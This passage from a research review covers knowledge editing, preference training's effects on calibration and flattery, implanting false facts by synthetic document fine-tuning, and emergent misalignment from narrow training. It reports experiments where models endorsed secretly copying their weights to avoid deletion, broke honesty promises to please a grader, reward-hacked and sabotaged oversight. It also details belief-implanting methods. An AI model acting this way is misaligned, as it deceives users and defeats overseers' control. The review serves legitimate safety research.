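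Liu and colleagues propose a way to get the same result as batch editing when edits arrive one at a time. Their method keeps a running sum of kkᵀ over the edited keys and the keys to be preserved. With each new edit, it uses this sum to adjust the accumulated update, including the parts from earlier edits. The stored matrix stays the same size however many edits arrive, although rounding errors can build up.

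Ordinary fine-tuning can also revisit facts from earlier in training. In *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, Yang and colleagues compared the fine-tuning method LocFT-BF with specialised editors after 3,000 ZsRE edits. The table gives each method's average score on five tests of general ability, including mathematics, translation and exam questions.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
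|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 57.3 | 44.8 | 58.5 |
| MEMIT | 25.7 | 18.1 | 47.9 |
| RECT | 15.0 | 14.9 | 16.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 54.7 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| RLEdit | 57.4 | 21.3 | 60.7 |
| UltraEdit | 55.9 | 44.2 | 59.3 |
| LocFT-BF | 57.0 | 42.7 | 59.1 |

AlphaEdit preserved Llama's abilities but not those of the other two models, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another. UltraEdit preserved the abilities of all three, but the models gave the new answer to only 35–40% of the edited questions, compared with 99% for LocFT-BF.

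RLEdit kept Llama's full score here, although it changed almost all the first tokens in the locality experiment. The two studies applied the edits differently, which may explain the contrast. Tests of general ability can also miss changes to individual facts, so a model that passes them may still have poor locality.

Yang and colleagues then used LocFT-BF to make 100,000 edits to Qwen2.5-72B. The model gave the new answer to 99.8% of the edited questions, and its average score for general ability fell only from 64.8% to 62.5%. When new facts arrive, the developer adds them to the accumulated set and fine-tunes on all of it, so this isn't sequential editing in the strict sense.

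*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) tests a method that teaches models new facts through background stories. It reports a modest decline on earlier edits over a short sequence of five batches, and no loss on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

### Does preference training carry an alignment tax?

Training a model to behave as people prefer can reduce its ability on other tasks, a loss called the alignment tax. The evidence for this loss is mixed. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks and found that the training improved mathematical problem-solving but had only a limited benefit for complex reasoning. However, one review of likelihood displacement cites repeated findings that DPO makes models worse at mathematics.

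Both results can be right, because the effect depends on the starting model and the preference pairs. Saeidi and colleagues compared starting models with SFT, without SFT and with full instruction tuning, and found that starting from the instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that standard DPO reduced accuracy when most of the rejected answers were true.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) looked for trade-offs between factuality, safety, conciseness and whether refusals offered helpful alternatives. They applied PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO to the same SFT version of LLaMA-7B, using about 9,700 general examples and 10,800 safety examples. A much larger model judged the results on each quality.

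The methods were about equally factual on prompts like the training examples. On other prompts, DPO and KTO were the most factual and the SFT model was the least, so preference training helped by this measure. But the factuality score for instructions included completeness, so a fuller answer could score higher without being more accurate. The judge agreed with people on 77.6% of factuality judgements and 63.2% of conciseness judgements. ORPO's safety dropped sharply on unfamiliar prompts.

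### Overconfidence and flattery

A model is calibrated if its answers are right about as often as its probabilities imply, so about 60% of the answers to which it gives a 60% probability should be right. Pretraining encourages calibration because a model gets the lowest prediction loss by matching the true frequencies. Preference training has a different objective and can undo this calibration even when the reward is accurate.

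Suppose a model can't tell many questions apart. The right answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest, and the model starts out calibrated, giving A a probability of 60%. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the average reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Maximising the RLHF objective multiplies the model's odds of A over B by e^(0.2/β).

| Strength of the KL penalty | Probability of A | Average reward |
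|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 0.520 |
| β = 1 | 64.7% | 0.529 |
| β = 0.1 | 91.7% | 0.583 |
| β = 0.01 | Nearly 100% | 0.600 |

Choosing A more often earns more reward, but A is still right only 60% of the time. At a β of 0.1, the model becomes badly overconfident without forgetting anything. This calculation shows how training can damage calibration, but the size of the effect in a real model depends on the reward and the length of training. A model could also learn to express its uncertainty in words if that earned more reward.

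Training on preferences for flattering answers can make a model less accurate in a similar way. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the reward is 0.6 for correcting it accurately and 1 for pleasing the user by agreeing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose the agreeable answer only 60% of the time. But with β at 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e⁴, or about 55. A model that corrected the user 90% of the time before training would do so only 14% of the time afterwards.

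Rewarding polish over accuracy can have the same effect. This fits Chaduvula and colleagues' finding that most of their models hallucinated more after standard DPO. An ordinary win rate could easily fail to show such a loss. Janiak and colleagues suggest that higher win rates in earlier work may partly reflect style or conciseness rather than accuracy.

### What the defences cost

Repeated factual edits push a few matrices away from the values that later layers were trained to work with, which can stop the model from functioning. Preference training can leave the stored knowledge in place but change which answers the model favours and make them less varied. Standard ability tests can detect the damage from repeated edits, but detecting the effects of preference training also requires checking calibration, testing responses to false claims, and measuring accuracy separately from style.

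A KL penalty limits how far the model's answers move. In the calibration example, a β of 1 keeps the probability of A close to 60%, but training then achieves only about 12% of the possible gain in reward, compared with 79% at a β of 0.1. The penalty applies only to answers to the training prompts, so it doesn't directly protect other subjects. The developer also has to run the reference model during training, which takes extra memory and computation.

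Mixing in ordinary data protects whatever that data covers, but it requires more training. Adding an equally long ordinary document for each new one doubles the amount of text. Locate-then-edit methods can similarly use keys from ordinary text to limit an edit. They calculate the necessary matrices in advance, but Yang and colleagues argue that this takes too much memory and time to be practical for much larger models.

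Restricting which weights change can make an edit less likely to generalise to other wordings. Yang and colleagues tried 160 locations in Llama-3-8B and found that the model could learn the edits at almost any of them. Changing a single matrix in a later layer preserved general abilities best, while changing whole layers, especially early ones, helped the edits generalise to reworded questions. After editing with LocFT-BF on CounterFact, Llama gave the new answer to 99.7% of the edited prompts but only 33.2% of the variants with irrelevant text in front.

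*EngramEdit* (2026) goes further by changing only the stored vectors for selected short sequences of words, and it penalises large changes to vectors that many texts share. After 5,000 sequential CounterFact edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general tasks, although its score for recognising paraphrases fell more than the other five. MFT-S, a method with the same restriction, also largely preserved the average score but was much worse at carrying edits over to other wordings.

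Averaging the original and trained weights needs no further training, and the combined model runs as fast as either one. But averaging shrinks the wanted changes along with the unwanted ones. In the earlier example with three keys, an equal average would halve the disturbance to Firefox but also leave Chrome's value at (0.5, 0.5), midway between Google and Apple. The developer therefore has to test several mixtures and decide how much of the new behaviour to give up.

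## Can a model be made to believe a new fact in depth?

Training on thousands of varied documents that take a false fact for granted can make a model treat that fact much like one it learned in pretraining. The model uses the fact in its work and defends it when challenged. This works best for plausible facts and often fails for facts that contradict basic knowledge. In several later experiments, an implanted belief changed what a model wrote about the subject but had little effect on what it did elsewhere.

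### What belief depth measures

AlphaEdit and similar methods often leave a model that gives the new answer but doesn't use it. Slocum and colleagues proposed belief depth as a way to distinguish this from a more thorough change. It measures how closely an implanted fact behaves like one from pretraining, and it has three parts:

- Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks and reasoning that concern it only indirectly.
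- Robustness is whether the model keeps to the fact when someone argues against it or tells the model to check its own beliefs.
- Internal representation is whether the model's activations for the fact resemble its activations for true statements.

Tests of belief need to challenge the new claim as well as check whether the model uses it across tasks, because a model that was playing along with a false premise might use it in many tasks but would probably drop it when challenged. They also need to examine the model's internal representations, since training could make it defend a claim that it still represents as false. "Belief" here means this pattern of behaviour and activations, so the tests don't depend on whether a language model can believe things as people do.

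### How synthetic documents implant a fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) starts from a written description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model uses this description to list kinds of document, such as news articles and textbooks, and then ideas for documents of each kind. It then writes and revises each document. Slocum and colleagues generated 40,000 documents per fact, each about 500 tokens long, for roughly $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained the target model to predict the text, as in pretraining.

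Each synthetic document starts with the same short tag, which is excluded from the loss. The model therefore learns what kind of text follows the tag but doesn't learn to write it. It comes to associate bringing up the fact with the tag, which is absent in ordinary use, but can still use the fact without it.

Training on varied documents helps a model use a new fact beyond direct questions about it. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different instructions they used to generate them. At one extreme, every document was a paraphrase of the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others on direct questions, but much worse on tests of whether they used the fact elsewhere.

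The researchers conclude that varied documents make the model connect the fact with more of its existing knowledge. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning generalises better when the training data includes inferences from the facts. But varied documents probably also state more of the fact's consequences outright, so some test questions may be closer to the training text.

Making the documents more realistic helped much less than making them consistent and direct. Naming well-known people and institutions instead of invented ones made no difference. Slocum and colleagues also began every document with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. This weakened belief in the least plausible facts but had little or no effect on the others, although the model identified the documents as false when asked about them.

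Instructing the model to pretend was much more effective at preventing belief. When the researchers trained a model on chats that began with an instruction to pretend the false facts were true, it no longer held to them without that instruction. They suggest the training changed how the model plays a role, but not how it normally answers.

### Prompting, AlphaEdit and SDF on 24 false facts

In the main comparison, Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. The facts fell into four groups:

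- Events after the model's training data ends, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025.
- Altered versions of earlier events, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV tour in 2022.
- Subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- Egregious errors, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance.

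They compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with prompting. For prompting, they had Claude write 20 system prompts that were as convincing as possible and used the most effective one.

Prompting and SDF both did well on generality. Apart from the egregious errors, models given a false fact by either method usually relied on it in practical tasks, questions about consequences and rough estimates. AlphaEdit did poorly on all three. One false fact was that traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked to improve a trading program, the SDF model built this effect into the code and cited the invented researcher who had supposedly discovered it. The AlphaEdit model's plan didn't use the effect.

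False facts taught by SDF held up much better under challenge than those given in a prompt. In one test, the system prompt told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions and arguing for the truth. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while SDF models mostly kept it, except for some egregiously false ones, and often tried to persuade the second model that it was true.

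For example, the researchers trained a model on the claim that Kansas voters narrowly approved an amendment removing abortion protections in August 2022. In reality, 59% voted against it. Even after the warning about false fine-tuning, the SDF model replied that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model answered correctly.

More reasoning didn't reliably weaken the beliefs either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer. However, 1,200 tokens is a short chain of thought by current standards, and the researchers point out that later models may get more training in questioning their own beliefs.

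Outside evidence weakened belief in the implanted fact more than argument did. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, belief fell substantially. But the original model shifted towards the false account by a similar amount when the search returned that instead. This suggests that the models defer to detailed search results in general, so the test is weak evidence of how deep the implanted belief was. That deference is still a practical problem for a developer whose model has web access.

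In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to make prompting work more like SDF. They trained a single Qwen3-8B model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting each document's fact in the prompt before it. They then put a new false fact in the prompt and counted how often the model's answers relied on it without mentioning where it came from. On simple questions, 9% of the original model's answers did so, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When challenged, however, their model abandoned the false facts more often than models trained by SDF on a single fact.

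### Facts that contradict basic knowledge

The model trained on the altered law of gravity used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the same law, it correctly identified the law as false. The model seems to have kept both the old and new versions, and the form of the question determined which one it used. In general, asking for criticism substantially reduced agreement with egregious errors but had less effect on the more plausible facts.

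SDF tended to work better on facts to which the original model already gave a higher probability. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions before training predicted most of the later belief scores with an r² of about 0.6. The model's ratings of each fact's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted them less well.

More documents can partly compensate for low plausibility. Models came to believe the more plausible facts after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious errors kept rising up to 40,000. Repeating documents did not fully replace adding new ones. In one case, repeating 2,000 documents for the same amount of training reduced belief on direct questions from 80% to 50%.

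### What truth probes can and can't detect

A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A standard truth probe calculates

P(statement is true) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the list of activations at the statement's last token, w is a list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry model. Slocum and colleagues trained such a probe on true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, then applied it to the implanted facts. An item counted as believed only if the probe classified the implanted statement as true and the original fact as false.

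Prompting and SDF both scored well on this test, except on the most blatantly false claims. But prompted models often abandoned the same claims when challenged, so a good score on a standard probe is weak evidence of deep belief.

Adversarial probes are a stricter test. A standard probe learns a boundary between true and false from ordinary facts, then shows which side the implanted ones fall on. An adversarial probe learns from implanted facts too, so it can find any boundary that separates the false ones from true statements. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and also used 20 subjects that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. Including implanted true facts prevented a probe from succeeding just by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

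These probes identified most of the false facts. With SDF, they missed all the false events dated after the training data ends and three of the five altered earlier events, so this test could not distinguish those facts from genuine knowledge.

A probe may be able to distinguish an implanted fact from true ones even if the model believes it. Suppose a model's activations consisted of two numbers, the first for truth and the second for surprise. Ordinary true statements have the values (1, 0), ordinary false ones (−1, 0) and implanted false ones (1, 1). The implanted statements have the same number for truth as the true ones. But a probe that subtracts twice the surprise from the truth gives true statements a score of 1 and both kinds of false statement a score of −1, so it separates true statements from false ones perfectly.

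Something like this may have happened in the real model. Slocum and colleagues found that an adversarial probe relied partly on features for false claims and conspiracy theories, and also on features for hypothetical scenarios and for things being normal rather than surprising. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text did, so the probe may have picked up their tone.

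Sutradhar and Roger looked more directly for signs of disbelief using the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activations in the middle of the model are making more likely. Words such as "false" and "mistaken" were prominent when the original model processed a false fact from its prompt. In an SDF model, they were prominent for other false facts but not for the one it had been trained on. This is some evidence against hidden disbelief, although a model could represent doubt in a way that these words don't capture.

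### Effects on neighbouring beliefs

*What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post, reports probe results for two small Llama 3 models trained on three egregious errors. Each set of test statements contained 20 that the new fact should make more likely, and their negations. The table shows the average change in the probability that a standard probe gave to each kind of statement.

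| False fact | Model | The fact itself | Likely consequences | Their negations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3B | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| | 8B | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| A new dwarf planet | 3B | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| | 8B | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Mathematical results that depend on location | 3B | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| | 8B | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The implanted fact always became more probable, but in the 8B model its consequences became more probable in only one case out of three. In the 3B model, more of the related beliefs changed in the right direction, but unrelated control statements also changed, so some of the apparent spread to related beliefs may be general disturbance.

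This is weaker evidence against SDF than it looks, because some of the consequences barely follow from the facts. One was that schools had updated their science curricula in 2025, which the discovery of a dwarf planet hardly implies. Statements that started with a low probability also rose most, and those that started high fell most. Some of this could be regression to the mean, since extreme first measurements tend to be followed by less extreme ones, but the control statements showed no such pattern.

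Training on false facts also made plainly true and plainly false statements harder to tell apart. In the 8B model, the gap between their average probabilities fell from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. The post attributes this to the falsehoods, because training on travel bookings or ordinary assistant conversations left the gap unchanged. But training on mathematics problems reduced the gap to 0.75, so unfamiliar material may have a similar effect even when it is true.

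Sutradhar and Roger found a related problem in models trained by SDF on one fact. When asked whether various names referred to something real or fictional, these models were worse than the original model at telling the two apart. Their scores on three standard tests of ability hardly changed.

### When an implanted belief doesn't change behaviour

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (ICML 2026) compares SDF with training on stated political views. SDF documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis shifted the model's sentiment on directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour in practical tasks. Training on liberal or conservative conversations had a smaller effect on questions further from the original subject, but it still influenced a task that tested for gender bias.

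This seems to contradict the success of the trading program and the smart oven. But the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between facts and preferences, because the subjects and the format of the training text also differed.

An independent researcher got mixed results from training Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents reporting that, in 2027, a research consortium had found that AI systems with long-term memory qualify as moral persons. The model scored highly on the tests of belief depth. On 50 questions about an AI that took money from its user after doing unpaid work, the share of answers that sided with the AI rose from almost zero to 38%. Putting the same information in the prompt raised that share further.

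The researcher then had another model hold long test conversations with the trained one. In a discussion of AI welfare, the trained model called itself a moral person and endorsed secretly copying its weights to avoid deletion, even though the invented findings were about other systems. In five workplace scenarios, some involving shutdown or a conflict between human and AI interests, it behaved much like the original model. The researcher ran each scenario only about five times.

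Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. Their test case was reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. A model that learns to do this in training can become harmful in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped a model with this belief could learn to cheat on coding problems without becoming more harmful generally.

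On tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues, the model expressed the belief much more often than the original model did, including when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its average scores for harmful behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Saying in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable prevented most of the harm. The implanted belief therefore passed the tests of belief depth but did not have the same effect on later training as an explicit instruction.

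### What could reconcile the results

SDF may work by teaching a model to play a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) raises this concern, and argues that checking an SDF belief is much like checking any other model belief. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against simple role-play. They compared an SDF model with a model told to pretend the false fact was true, in scenarios where a false answer would cause real harm. For subtle errors and altered events, the model told to pretend gave up the false fact much more often.

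A difference in how often models retrieve the fact explains more of the disagreement. Slocum and colleagues use only tasks that have some connection to the implanted fact, and they leave ambiguous answers out of their rates. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 10 clearly fit the false fact, 2 clearly fit the true one and 88 fit neither. Leaving out the 88 gives a belief rate of 10 out of 12, or 83%. A study that counted all 100 answers would find the false fact in only 10% of them.

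In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report that SDF reliably changed answers to direct questions in early experiments, but the new belief often failed to appear in practical tasks. They therefore left out the tag and the web text, both of which reduce irrelevant mentions. Recall was still low in some settings. The model trained on the moral status of AI also seemed to need a cue, such as the year 2027 or the phrase "long-horizon". Many of the belief tests contained that phrase, which may be why the model did so well on them.

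The facts also differ in how they bear on the task. Setting a smart oven requires a temperature, so a model that retrieves 450°F will probably use it. A belief about factory farming only gives the model a reason to act differently, so a model could accept that factory farming causes great suffering and still write the chicken recipe a user asked for. Training on political conversations acts more directly on which answers the model favours.

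Højmark and colleagues found evidence that the same belief can affect different models very differently. They trained an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 on documents that described what the model's automated grader rewards and said that OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. The late version broke an explicit promise to be honest in 87% of cases when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, and in 9% when they said it rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Unless the late version absorbed the documents better, further training had made it more inclined to act on beliefs about its grader.

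Adding an association also seems easier than replacing one. Jose and Stastny used documents to link reward hacking with particular ethical positions that the model had no previous reason to connect with it, and models that later learned to cheat adopted those positions. The documents calling reward hacking acceptable did not overcome the existing link between cheating and bad behaviour. The pattern resembles Slocum and colleagues' results for facts, where new events were the easiest to implant and errors about basic science the hardest.

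## Why does some narrow training change behaviour far outside its subject?

The effects of narrow training can spread widely when its examples share a manner or attitude that the model can reproduce most easily by changing how it answers in general. Nearly all the evidence comes from supervised fine-tuning. In the most direct test with preference pairs, DPO made one model rank harmful answers higher on many subjects, but didn't make it write misaligned answers to open questions.

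### Insecure code and bad advice

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) described the best-known case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code in that control was equally flawed, so the effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about the assistant.

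In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a different control, in which GPT-4o answered the same requests with correct code. They also extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Supervised fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers didn't. For example, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first when asked for quick ways to make money.

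A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect can't come only from losing safety training.

How often a model gives harmful answers depends heavily on the question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on the insecure code. They sampled many answers to each question, and a judge scored each answer from 0 (totally harmful) to 100 (totally harmless). The first column of scores is for the pretrained model, before any instruction tuning.

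| Subject of the question | Pretrained model | Instruction-tuned model | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wish | 89.8 | 100.0 | 77.8 |
| Making money quickly | 86.6 | 97.1 | 79.8 |
| Feeling bored | 97.4 | 100.0 | 83.0 |
| Having had enough of a husband | 67.9 | 99.1 | 93.7 |
| Ruling the world | 87.2 | 100.0 | 93.8 |
| Gender roles | 77.7 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Guests for a dinner party | 98.0 | 99.9 | 99.0 |

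Scores for the wish question averaged 77.8 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Most answers were probably harmless, while a minority were very harmful. The answer format also affected scores. The question about making money quickly scored 73.7 when the model had to fill in a template and 96.6 when it had to answer in JSON, a structured data format.

Some published rates of emergent misalignment may be too high. *we need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post, reports that Qwen3-4B appeared misaligned by the usual measure even after supervised fine-tuning on benign datasets. After reading the answers, its authors concluded that the measure counts several kinds of response that aren't emergent misalignment.

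Zhang and colleagues found something similar with chemistry questions from an online forum. Training on the most downvoted answers made models broadly misaligned, and training on the most upvoted ones did so to a lesser degree. The result for upvoted answers is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' result for correct answers. The style of forum posts could have affected both chemistry models, so the difference between them is better evidence that bad content has an effect than either model's score alone.

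### Old bird names and Israeli dishes

Training on harmless answers can also have broad effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4.1 on 208 examples that asked for a bird species and answered with a name used in the 19th century but not today. The model then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. It cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct only between 1876 and 1889.

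In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model to use the German names of cities that are now in Poland or Czechia. The model then behaved as if it were in Germany between the 1920s and 1940s. In a third, they trained a model to name only Israeli foods when asked for a dish, and its answers to political questions became partisan in favour of Israel. Internal features related to Israel in general became more active, while features for Israeli food did not.

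The effect also appeared when the researchers repeated selected experiments on open models, so it isn't limited to GPT-4.1. But they chose a few striking cases and don't claim to know how often narrow datasets have such effects. They offer no general method for predicting when these effects will occur.

### Favourite teams and slanted economics

The experiments closest in subject to ordinary preference training taught models to express tastes or opinions. But they trained the models on supervised answers, without rejected alternatives.

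Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on answers to a single question, "What's your favorite sports team?", using 98 answers naming teams from coastal US states for one copy and 99 naming teams from the South for the other. Terry predicted that the coastal model would become more liberal and the southern one more conservative.

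He asked each model to rate its agreement on nine political questions from 0 to 9, and recorded the probabilities of its five most likely answers. The original model put more than 95% of the probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. Both trained models spread the probability more widely, and on some questions their typical answer moved by several points. But the two resembled each other, and neither leaned clearly left or right. For example, both supported the right to bear arms more than the original model did, and both supported abortion.

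Since opposite regions led to similar answers, their politics probably explain little of the change. Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions, which the original model tended to deny having. They had also become less coherent. When he asked the coastal model why it fully supported abortion, one reply was about choosing ingredients for tacos. A third model, trained on something like favourite colours, would have helped to separate these explanations.

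Slanted answers about economics had a more predictable effect. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with right-leaning, left-leaning or balanced answers. The answers were in dry academic prose and contained nothing that a moderation filter would block. A judge rated the political lean of each model's answers on other subjects, from criminal justice to holiday plans.

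The right-leaning training moved the model's answers on most subjects to the right, and the left-leaning training moved them to the left, with average shifts of −0.19 and +0.17 on the judge's scale. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed. Multiple-choice questions that needed no judge showed much the same pattern. The balanced model also ended up to the right of the original, so part of the right-leaning model's shift may come from the subject or academic style of the training text.

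The effect was smaller in Gemma-3 12B, where the average shifts were −0.04 and +0.09. It was also smaller on OpinionsQA, an existing test based on opinion surveys. GPT-4.1's partisan score on that test was +0.05 before training, +0.01 after right-leaning training and +0.07 after left-leaning training.

Putting five training examples in the prompt reproduced most of the shift that fine-tuning caused on economics questions, but little of the right-leaning model's shift on other subjects. When asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about [group]?", the right-leaning model gave extreme answers 28% of the time, while the original model gave none.

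Political identity explains only part of this. On prompts designed to draw out hard-left views, the extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.37 in the left-leaning model and to 0.31 in the right-leaning one. Much of the increase must therefore reflect a greater tendency to state extreme views of any kind, as Terry suggested for his sports models. Graham and colleagues also found that right-leaning models more often chose to turn right at a fork in the road, which looks more like an association between words than a political outlook.

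A developer could cause such a shift without intending to. Training on 62 practical business and finance questions produced about three quarters of the shift that the economics sets did. Style alone can also change behaviour outside the training subject. Graham and colleagues rewrote accurate answers about food safety in the voice of a wellness magazine, keeping the facts the same, and trained a model on them. The model's score for challenging users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58.

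Training a model to express unpopular tastes can also lead it to give harmful answers. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* describes fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to express a liking for unpopular music, architecture and the like. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time on average, and further experiments indicated that this happened because the tastes were unpopular.

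### Does it happen with preference pairs?

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested DPO directly. They built 1,000 preference pairs about medicine and 1,000 about finance. In each pair, the chosen answer was plausible but harmful advice and the rejected answer was sound advice. One pair concerns advice to the parent of a two-year-old who has had her first seizure. The chosen answer is that there is usually no need to rush to hospital, and the rejected answer is that a medical professional must see her that day.

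They used the same pairs for DPO, for SFT on the chosen answers alone, and to fine-tune a separate reward model. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer after training on the medical pairs. The 799 test pairs covered eight subjects, including medicine.

| Base model | Before training | SFT | DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 54.2 | 66.8 | 87.6 |
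| Qwen3-8B | 22.5 | 46.3 | 30.0 | 91.5 |

The first column is for the language models. The reward models had never favoured the harmful answer before this training.

DPO changed Llama's ranking of answers more than SFT did. But when Puri and Prakash asked the models open questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, none of the DPO models' 800 answers were misaligned, compared with 1.2–8% after SFT. One possible reason is that DPO can widen the margin between harmful and sound answers just by making the sound ones less likely, whereas SFT has to make the harmful ones more likely. Puri and Prakash didn't check this explanation.

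The result doesn't show that DPO is safe in general. Each model was trained on the pairs only once, and longer training or a smaller β might have a different effect. The pairs also covered harmful advice on only two subjects, and both base models have 8 billion parameters.

The reward models are a greater concern because a language model learns from their scores in RLHF. After training on one subject, they usually preferred harmful advice on the seven others. On the open questions, they favoured harmful answers in 17% of pairs after the medical training and 37% after the financial training, up from 0.5%. Training on medical pairs whose chosen answer was merely more polite had no such effect on the open questions. Puri and Prakash did not train a language model with these scores.

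Reinforcement learning can cause broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers about code, health, law or cars. The model became misaligned on other subjects, and more so if it had no safety training. A reward is a single number, so the model couldn't have learned this misalignment by copying text from a misaligned author. But in another experiment, models that learned to exploit flaws in real coding tasks became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight without becoming broadly misaligned.

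### A persona that already fits the examples

Betley and colleagues explain the bird experiment with probability. Training favours whichever kind of speaker makes the examples likely, and a modern assistant would almost never give only archaic names. Suppose a modern assistant gave an archaic name 1% of the time and a 19th-century speaker did so 50% of the time. Each example would then multiply the odds in favour of the 19th-century speaker by 50, and 208 examples would multiply them by about 10³⁵³. That would overcome almost any initial odds in favour of the modern assistant.

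The training examples alone can't explain why the change extends beyond birds, because they fit a 19th-century speaker and a speaker who is modern except when naming birds equally well. Which one the model learns depends on how readily it could represent each before fine-tuning. Pretraining text contains many 19th-century speakers, but probably none who sound that way only when naming birds.

Experiments on emergent misalignment support this. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into simpler features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. One feature that had become more active seemed to represent a toxic character. Adding this feature to the original model's activity made its answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the trained models' activity improved their answers. An alternative character, such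 as a "bad boy persona", sometimes appeared in the o3-mini models' reasoning.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports related features in four open models after fine-tuning. Strengthening a single feature made previously well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

These interventions show that a few internal features can control the behaviour, but not that a persona is the right description in every case. A southern sports fan is an easy character to infer from 99 southern teams, but Terry's model didn't take on the politics such a fan might be expected to have. In their summary of the economics study, Graham and colleagues say that the models seem to adopt specific personas but that the mechanism is still unknown.

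Zhang and colleagues tested how much the pretrained model determines the misaligned model's behaviour. On their two larger sets of questions, the correlation between the pretrained model's harmlessness scores and those of the misaligned models averaged about 0.3, so the pretrained model's scores account for only about 9% of the variation in the others. For example, the pretrained model did worst on the question about a husband, while the misaligned model did worst on the one about a wish. Training on insecure code therefore doesn't simply return a model to its pretrained state.

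The model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training was more informative, predicting between 22% and 52% of the variation in harmlessness afterwards. So the starting model influences where the harm appears, but much of the variation must come from the training data or other causes.

### Why a broad change can cost less

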